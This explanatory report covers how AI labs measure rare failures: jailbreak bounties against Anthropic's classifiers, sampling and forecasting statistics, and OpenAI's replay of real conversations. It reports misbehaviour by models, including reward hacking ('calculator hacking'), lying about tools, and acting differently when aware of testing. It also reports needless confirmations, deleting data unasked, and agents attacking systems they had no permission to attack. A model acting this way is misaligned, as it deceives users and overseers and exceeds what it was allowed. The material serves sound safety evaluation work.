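Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that monitor a conversation and stop it if Claude starts to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed. They mainly guard against universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. These are more dangerous than isolated failures because a novice would need many correct answers to make a weapon.

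In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). No one got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable.

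The team then built a lighter version, which cut the success rate of artificially generated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised the share of real conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds that this increase, which amounts to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. The thousands of hours of human attacks were directed at the earlier system, not the lighter one, although they are often quoted together with the 0.38-point increase.

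In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. In a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and because the company did not update the classifiers during the week.

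*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor. A detector that uses very little compute screens all traffic based on the model's internal activations and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. During December 2025, the system scored real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background (a shadow deployment) and marked 0.05% of them for refusal. Testers attacked the same system for about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. As of January 2026, they had found no universal jailbreak.

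The paper compares four designs on both measures.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Adversarial queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but this is weak evidence that it is harder to break, because testers found only one vulnerability. If it were as easy to break as the previous generation, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The absence of a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours is also limited evidence, because at the public demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, there would be a 63% chance of finding none. Results also depend on who does the testing. No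 participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from an earlier 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only 32% when compared with the 0.073% that the paper measured for the previous generation, and both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. The final system's clearest advantage is that it uses 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation.

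The same summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of "harmless queries", but in the paper it is a share of all production queries. Some of the refused queries may have been real attempts to get help with a weapon, so the 0.05% is an upper limit on the rate of false alarms.

Neither measurement shows how common successful misuse is. To estimate that, Anthropic would also need to know how often real users attack the system and how often those attacks succeed.

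### The weighting formula

Suppose a company sorts its traffic into groups, called strata, so that it can sample or test each one separately. If it knows how much of the traffic falls into each stratum and how often the chatbot fails there, then

prevalence = Σₛ (share of usage in stratum *s* × failure rate in stratum *s*).

The earlier calculation with the 66.8% failure rate from New Mexico was the simplest case of this formula, with one risky stratum and no failures elsewhere. Here is an invented example with three strata, counted by response. The "sensitive" stratum covers subjects such as drugs or self-harm when the people raising them are not trying to get around the rules.

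| Stratum | Share of responses | Failure rate | Contribution to prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Sensitive | 1% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Adversarial | 0.1% | 20% | 0.020% |
| All responses | 100% | | 0.026% |

About three quarters of the violations come from the adversarial stratum, which makes up an estimated 0.1% of responses. The total therefore depends mainly on the size of that stratum. If its share is actually 0.3%, and the ordinary share is correspondingly smaller, the prevalence is about 0.066%. Raising the adversarial failure rate from 20% to 60% has the same effect. Running thousands more attacks to measure the 20% failure rate more precisely gains a company little if its estimate of the 0.1% share could be wrong by a factor of three.

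That share is difficult to measure because even a few false flags can inflate a rare category. If the sorting model mistakenly puts 0.1% of ordinary responses into the adversarial stratum, the stratum appears to be twice its real size. Multiplying this inflated share by the 20% failure rate from adversarial tests brings the total to 0.046%. But if the company samples real responses from the stratum as sorted, only about 10% will be violations, since half are ordinary, and the total will be the correct 0.026%. Sorting errors cancel out only when the failure rate is measured on the same sorted traffic, not in a separate test.

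Test results have two other weaknesses as inputs. Professional testers may be better or worse at attacking than the people who attack the real product. The published rate may also use the wrong unit, such as the share of requests that succeed at least once in 50 tries. That rate is much too high for this formula, which needs the share of individual responses that fail, because a user who tries the same thing 50 times already counts as 50 responses in the usage share.

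### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

A company can also use strata to decide which real responses to examine. A simple random sample of 10,000 responses from the invented traffic would contain, on average, 10 adversarial responses and 2.6 violations in total. The margin of error would be about 0.032 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.026% prevalence of violations.

If the company draws *n*ₛ responses from each stratum, and *w*ₛ and *f*ₛ are the stratum's share and failure rate, the variance of the weighted estimate is

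Σₛ *w*ₛ² *f*ₛ(1 − *f*ₛ) / *n*ₛ.

For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when each *n*ₛ is proportional to *w*ₛ√(*f*ₛ(1 − *f*ₛ)). In this example, that means roughly 7,400 ordinary responses, 1,700 sensitive ones and 900 adversarial ones.

This sample would contain about 189 violations, or 1.9%, which is more than 70 times the true prevalence. To correct for this, the company gives each response less weight the more over-represented its stratum is. A random sample would have 10 adversarial responses instead of 900, so each one counts as 1/90 of a response, and the 180 adversarial violations count as 2. Each sensitive response counts as 1/17, which turns 8.5 violations into 0.5. Each ordinary response counts as 1.34. The weighted total is 2.6 violations per 10,000, or 0.026%, which matches the true prevalence. The margin of error falls to about 0.008 percentage points, and a simple random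 sample would need about 145,000 responses to match it.

Heavier sampling also makes some of the grader's errors less harmful. With the grader from the earlier example, which catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, the adversarial part of the sample would produce about 162 correct flags and fewer than one false flag. The ordinary part would produce about seven false flags, which would add 0.1 percentage points to the estimate if nobody removed them, but seven are few enough for a person to check.

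The margin of 0.008 points depends on the assumption that the ordinary stratum's failure rate is about 0.001%, which the sample is too small to confirm. By the rule of three, finding no violations in 7,400 ordinary responses shows only that the rate is below about 0.04%, and a rate that high would contribute more violations than the other two strata together. Ruling out a rate above 0.001% would take about 300,000 ordinary responses without a violation. Stratified sampling saves work only to the extent that the company has sorted its traffic well, so the company needs other evidence that the ordinary conversations are safe.

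Williams and colleagues suggest the same technique for much rarer failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a million, so they propose sampling in a way that makes failures more likely and then correcting for the bias. They add that this would still miss failures that arise only from new abilities if the old prompts never elicit those abilities.

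### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Another way to study rare failures is to estimate how likely each test prompt is to cause one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. A prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure will almost certainly pass a single test, but it is more worrying than one with a 1 in a billion chance.

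As the number of prompts grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to grow as well. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one prompt in *n* reaches, so that *Q*(1,000) is roughly the highest probability to expect among 1,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues find that, for large *n*, this level approximately follows a power law,

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *C* and *k* are constants that depend on the model, the behaviour and the kind of prompt. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. To estimate the constants, they take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities in the test set, transform the numbers so that the power law becomes a straight line, and fit the line.

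In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *Q* by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. Continuing the pattern gives the following forecasts.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
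|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would almost certainly not elicit the behavior in this case, but a million prompts from users would probably include one that elicits it about once in 15 tries.

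The same curve also forecasts the share of prompts whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one failure if every prompt gets one response. The second forecast uses the earlier formula for repeated attempts, with a separate probability for each prompt: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts using between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with results on up to 90,000 others. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That accuracy is useful for telling a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but not for telling a 1% risk from a 5% risk.

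Over all test sizes, the new method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test prompts, was off by a factor of about 250. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new one. An underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

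Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. Software can compute this without generating any responses, but a real harmful answer could take many forms. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and searched them for a keyword associated with useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. However, repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, and the keyword can appear in an answer that contains no useful instructions.

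The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, so a release changes only the number of prompts. This was true in the experiments because the same model wrote both sets. Jones and colleagues hope that past usage or a small trial release can supply representative prompts for many risks. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that users may find new applications for it. They also tested increases of at most about a thousandfold in the number of prompts, while large chatbots answer billions of queries a day.

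Even a representative sample could mislead if the traffic is as mixed as in the invented example. A random sample of 1,000 responses would include about ten sensitive prompts and one adversarial one. The ten highest probabilities, which determine the forecast, would come mostly from people who were not attacking the chatbot, so the forecast could badly underestimate what attackers will achieve. A separate forecast for each stratum would be safer. Out of 100 million responses, 100,000 would be adversarial, so a forecast from 1,000 adversarial prompts would have to extrapolate only a hundredfold, well within the range of the experiments. It would still be difficult to get 1,000 prompts that resemble what attackers will send after the release, because attackers will drop the prompts that don't work.

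## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Prompts that made older models fail are a poor guide to how often a new model will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI has tried to forecast that rate directly by taking real conversations with its current model, cutting them off after one of the user's messages, and having the unreleased model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI team that compared Challenging Prompts with real violation rates, call this deployment simulation and used it to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

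### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a half-marathon training plan, then a shopping list, and then the total price of everything on it. A simulation could use this conversation as follows.

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. If it draws the question about the price, it keeps the conversation up to that point, including the old model's first two replies, and deletes the rest. Software has already removed account identifiers and identifying details.
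2. The new model, known as the candidate, reads this opening and writes its own answer about the price.
3. An automated audit searches the candidate's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the instructions for the grader of each category. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that category.
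5. If OpenAI releases the model, the team runs the same graders on its real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

Let *r*(*X* → *Y*) be the rate of some misbehaviour when candidate *X* continues conversations that users had with model *Y*, and let *r*(*X*) be the rate in *X*'s own conversations after release. The method treats *r*(*X* → *Y*) as an estimate of *r*(*X*). The estimate can be wrong if users bring different conversations to the new model, or if the simulation doesn't run the model exactly as the real product does. Williams and colleagues cite a 2013 precedent from online advertising, in which Léon Bottou and others asked what a deployed system would have done if one part of it had been different.

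The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the models were "Thinking" versions, which write out private reasoning before they answer. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, employees' chats, conversations with file attachments, and everything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex.

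Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine cover what OpenAI calls misalignment, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply, and for the misalignment categories it also read the model's private reasoning.

The same grader produces both the forecast and the later measurement, so comparing them does not reveal the grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 10 in every 100,000 harmless replies, and the true violation rate rises from 1 to 5 per 100,000. The measured rate then rises from about 11 to about 15 per 100,000. A forecast of 15 would look perfect, even though the measured rate rose by only about a third while the true rate quintupled.

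### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. They include some of the best forecasts and the worst one.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
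| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, which shows the method at its best, GPT-5.4 lied about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2 had, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across all three releases was off by a factor of 1.5, such as a forecast of 15 or 6.7 when the real rate is 10. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

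A company deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. Nine of the disallowed-content categories also have a Challenging Prompts score. Across the three releases, the real rate in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

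Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where successive models had all failed 0.0% of the prompts. In the other ten cases, Challenging Prompts predicted a direction and was right seven times, compared with nine for the simulation. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than chance, with the simulation getting 8 of 14 right and Challenging Prompts getting 9.

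In a forum summary, Williams and colleagues attribute the 92% to their study of GPT-5.4, but only four of the 13 cases come from that release. The other nine are retrospective, so OpenAI could already have measured the rates the team was predicting. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in all four cases and Challenging Prompts in two, which is promising, but the sample is very small.

The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. This figure overstates how good the forecasts are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between the forecasts and the real rates, compared with 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used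 as the forecast.

### Two preregistered claims

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts and tests, filing them with an outside registry so that they could not quietly change them later. They predicted that the simulation would beat two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. The other converts Challenging Prompts scores into rates, using the relationship between the two in earlier models.

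They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome. If a forecast gives a probability *p* of misbehaviour per reply, and *K* of *N* real replies misbehave, the penalty is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

Under this rule, the penalty for being wrong by a given factor is roughly proportional to how common the behaviour is, so a few common categories can determine the overall result. For example, the penalty for forecasting half the real rate is about 100 times as large for a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs 3 times.

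To compute a p-value, the team took the difference between the two methods' penalties in each category and considered every way of flipping the signs. The nine Challenging Prompts categories give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs, all equally likely if the two methods were equally good. The p-value is the share of these combinations in which the simulation does at least as well as it actually did.

The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, 2026. It improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, filed new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the real rates the next day. The second set was therefore made after the release but before the team saw the outcomes. The first set may also have come slightly after the release, since the measurement window began on March 12 and was supposed to start seven days after the release, which implies a release on March 5. After seeing the real rates,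 the team found and corrected two mistakes in its baselines, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

| Forecasts | p-value against "no change" | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Filed April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The claim that the simulation predicts better than assuming "no change" failed at every stage. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was higher. Without the fabricated facts category, its average penalty would have been lower.

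The simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts is only just statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, since 24 of the 512 sign patterns were at least as favourable to the simulation. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts from March 6 did not convincingly beat either baseline.

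They say the first failure happened because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which made "no change" a good guess, while the simulation had a fixed bias that showed up even where nothing had changed. The simulation was closer than "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is certain to be wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and a company can't know in advance which they will be. But a forecast of no change could not have warned anyone that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often.

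### Calculator hacking

With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. If a user asked for the total price of a shopping list, it might type the sum into the browser and present the answer as something it had looked up. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, which means exploiting the way training scores a model instead of doing the task as intended. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic over the period they studied.

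OpenAI ran its automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before release. OpenAI's post puts this more strongly in one place, saying the simulation "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", but the test was retrospective. It is also a single success with a fairly common behaviour, so it gives little idea of how many rarer behaviours the audit would miss.

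For GPT-5.4, the team had predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. A kind that occurred at that rate would be expected to appear about 20 times in the 700,000 real conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The audit of those conversations found no new kind. This supports the prediction only if the audit reliably detects any behaviour that appears at least 10 times, which the team assumed.

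The simulation could detect calculator hacking, but its forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do it was the worst in the study. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times the forecast. Chance can't explain the gap, because a simulation of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the real rate, and the forecast corresponds to about three.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued its own users' conversations. The total error is then the product of two parts:

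*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The first part compares two simulations that differ only in whose conversations they use, so it measures the effect of relying on GPT-5.2's conversations. The second compares a simulation with reality for the same model and the same kind of conversations, so it measures how closely the simulation reproduces the product. The two parts can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

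The first part was at most a factor of about 2.5 in every category, so the second must account for a factor of at least 8 for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the candidate through different software from the real product's, which they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking involves misusing a browser tool, so such differences probably affect it more than they affect, say, hateful writing.

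The small effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations is good news for the method, because a company can improve its software but can't obtain conversations with a model nobody has used. The team also thinks newer conversations would have helped. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from December 11 to January 31, while the team measured GPT-5.4's real rates from March 12 to March 26. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between that model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's hidden instructions.

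### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, so a low failure rate in a test may not carry over to real use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model puts it into words. Williams and colleagues expected that using the openings of real conversations would reduce it, and measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete conversation and judged whether it came from a test or real use. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and another searched for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how the model will be graded or watched.

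| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges it to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

OpenAI reports that the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures, and that the separate copy of the model classified 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. The copy relied mostly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. When it misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was often doing schoolwork or trying out what ChatGPT could do.

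The traditional tests in this comparison included a mathematics competition, coding benchmarks and scenarios designed to provoke scheming. Some of these look very different from ordinary chats, so the size of the gap is unsurprising. OpenAI says that many of its own tests, including Challenging Prompts, come from real traffic and don't have this problem. Any advantage of the simulation over Challenging Prompts must therefore come mainly from sampling conversations at random rather than from concealing the test.

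The simulated conversations in this experiment were also the easiest kind to make convincing, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the candidate model has to continue conversations from another model, and a capable candidate might detect that the earlier replies are not in its style.

Results for newer models are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a very low rate of metagaming in simulated conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released that July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes a simulation in which models continued coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of those tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI discounts the comparison with the original traffic because that traffic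 came from several different models, and it reports that metagaming was almost equally common in simulated and real work. Even so, Astra's 9.6% rate is a reason for caution about its good results in the same simulation.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

A coding agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because it acts on things outside the conversation. It may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers hundreds of times in one task. OpenAI usually can't restore all of those systems to their earlier state, and running an untested model on the live systems could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict.

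Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the response to each tool call. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original conversation, so that it could return the same result when the candidate made the same call;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where it could run commands;
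- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 the same opening with two different endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

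This is a good result, but the team had tuned the prompts for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and another judge might do better. In the two later system cards, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated ending won about 42% of comparisons. The first of the aids is less useful when the new model approaches a task differently from the old one, and these may well be the cases that matter most.

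The purpose of fooling a judge is to measure rates of misaligned behaviour accurately. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, OpenAI described the resulting rates as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

### Replaying public conversations

People outside OpenAI can't sample its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether the public WildChat collection could be used instead. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the final reply in 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, then compared how often replies were flagged with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

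Simulations based on WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat simulations also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is better than might be expected from conversations recorded in 2023 and 2024 with much older models. The estimates are accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but using them to choose the safer of two models would give the wrong answer more than a third of the time.

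Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the graders for the misalignment categories couldn't see it, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Williams and colleagues caution that WildChat may be a better guide to OpenAI's models than to other companies', because its conversations were with earlier versions of ChatGPT. They have checked WildChat only for chat, not for agents.

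### What a replay leaves out

Each simulation covers a single reply. If a new model tends to give way after an hour of persuasion, this will show up only in openings where a user had already spent an hour persuading the old model. The old model's replies also shaped what users wrote. Someone who got a cold answer about a breakup may have changed the subject, while a warmer model might have drawn them into a much longer conversation.

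In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more than one turn did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Their comparison of GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's also captures some of the ways users adapt to a new model. That effect was at most a factor of about 2.5, so it can't fully explain why the simulation missed the rise in emotional reliance, where the forecast was too low by a factor of three. However, the two models were similar products released a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a big change in what a model can do. For example, if ChatGPT gained a new tool, no old conversation would contain a request to use it.

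OpenAI also does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Forecasts just above that limit are unreliable too. The forecast for extremism in GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000, but the real rate was 4.6. If the simulation used the whole GPT-5.2 sample, that forecast corresponds to two or three flagged replies.

Replaying ordinary conversations also can't show what a model does in situations that users never create. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI writes that very difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, were central to the incident, and a sample of ChatGPT conversations is unlikely to contain anything like them.

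### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI included experimental forecasts in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and since the study it considers the method better validated. The GPT-5.6 card includes forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol based on conversations with GPT-5.5. These forecasts cover the model's own output, so users could see lower rates if the product filters it.

For example, OpenAI forecasts in the card that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies will violate the harassment policy. Williams and colleagues had measured 63.4 in real GPT-5.4 conversations, but OpenAI warns that its policies and graders change over time, so the lower figure may not reflect an improvement. It is more useful to compare simulations of the old and new models made with the same software. By that measure, disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed responses about mental health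 would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

OpenAI called a change significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories. With 20 categories, about two would pass that test even if nothing had changed. The simulation also contained no calculator hacking, but this offers limited reassurance because the earlier simulation badly underestimated that behavior, although OpenAI has improved the software since then.

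In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the shift from testing with challenging prompts to testing with ordinary traffic. He cares little whether a determined user can get the model to make hateful statements, as long as they are rare in practice. That makes sense for hateful statements, which each do limited damage, but not for help with a weapon.

Without step 5 of the method, checking the forecasts after release, readers have to take the company's word that they are accurate. OpenAI did not complete this step for GPT-5.5. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the software had changed too much since the previous card for a fair comparison, and OpenAI will prioritize making such checks possible in future. One forecast about coding agents did receive some support. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting data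 without asking, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its own staff used the model.

The Astra card continues this work with 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Graders found actions that serious in 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%), a gap too wide to be chance. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer such attempts. However, graders flagged searches for passwords and other credentials more often in Astra than in Sol.

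The same card reports an adversarial test of both models. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and added a tempting target that the models had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. Astra did better than Sol in both measurements, but Sol's rate of serious misbehaviour was about 400 times as high in the test as in the simulated office work, where it was 0.135%. Without the test, OpenAI's staff would have had only the lower figure.

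## Copied news articles in test prompts and in millions of chat logs

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, whose Copilot chatbot runs on OpenAI's models, for copying millions of its articles without permission. A federal court in New York now handles the case together with similar ones from authors and other publishers. The Times showed that OpenAI's model could be made to reproduce articles almost word for word, and OpenAI answered that ordinary users don't use ChatGPT that way. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million real conversations, so experts for both sides have searched usage data that normally only the company can see.

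### The examples in the complaint

Exhibit J to the complaint contained 100 examples from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Each prompt was the opening of a Times article, and the model continued with a long passage that mostly matched the original. An article's opening is about the strongest prompt a tester can use to elicit the rest, because a language model predicts how a text continues. The complaint also showed ChatGPT reproducing an article one paragraph at a time for a user who claimed to be stuck behind the paywall.

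OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results. In its timeline of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of going "to elaborate lengths to intentionally manipulate prompts". If there were 20,000 attempts, 100 successes would be a rate of 0.5%, but that figure would mean little because the Times was choosing examples for a lawsuit and may have left out other successes.

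The prompts are also less artificial than OpenAI suggests. Someone who can see an article's first paragraph above a paywall has an obvious reason to ask for the rest. Measuring how many people do so requires usage data, which the exhibit doesn't provide.

At that stage, a plaintiff only needs to show that its claim is plausible. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein let major parts of the case proceed in April 2025. He found that the examples, together with widely publicised cases of copying by users, supported a plausible inference that users were infringing copyright.

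### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. The publishers later asked for 120 million conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, by the lawyer Lee (2026), OpenAI offered 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough". The publishers accepted.

A sample of 20 million chat logs was a reasonable size for what the publishers expected to find. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) noted that the publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of outputs were relevant. The sample would then contain 200 to 1,200 relevant outputs, enough to measure the rate to within about 14% of its value at worst.

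In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample for keywords and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' articles, because the publishers themselves estimated that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this in November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole de-identified sample. Judge Stein affirmed her order on January 5, 2026. He accepted that users had real privacy interests in their conversations, but considered three safeguards sufficient: the reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who may use the material.

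### Why the other conversations matter

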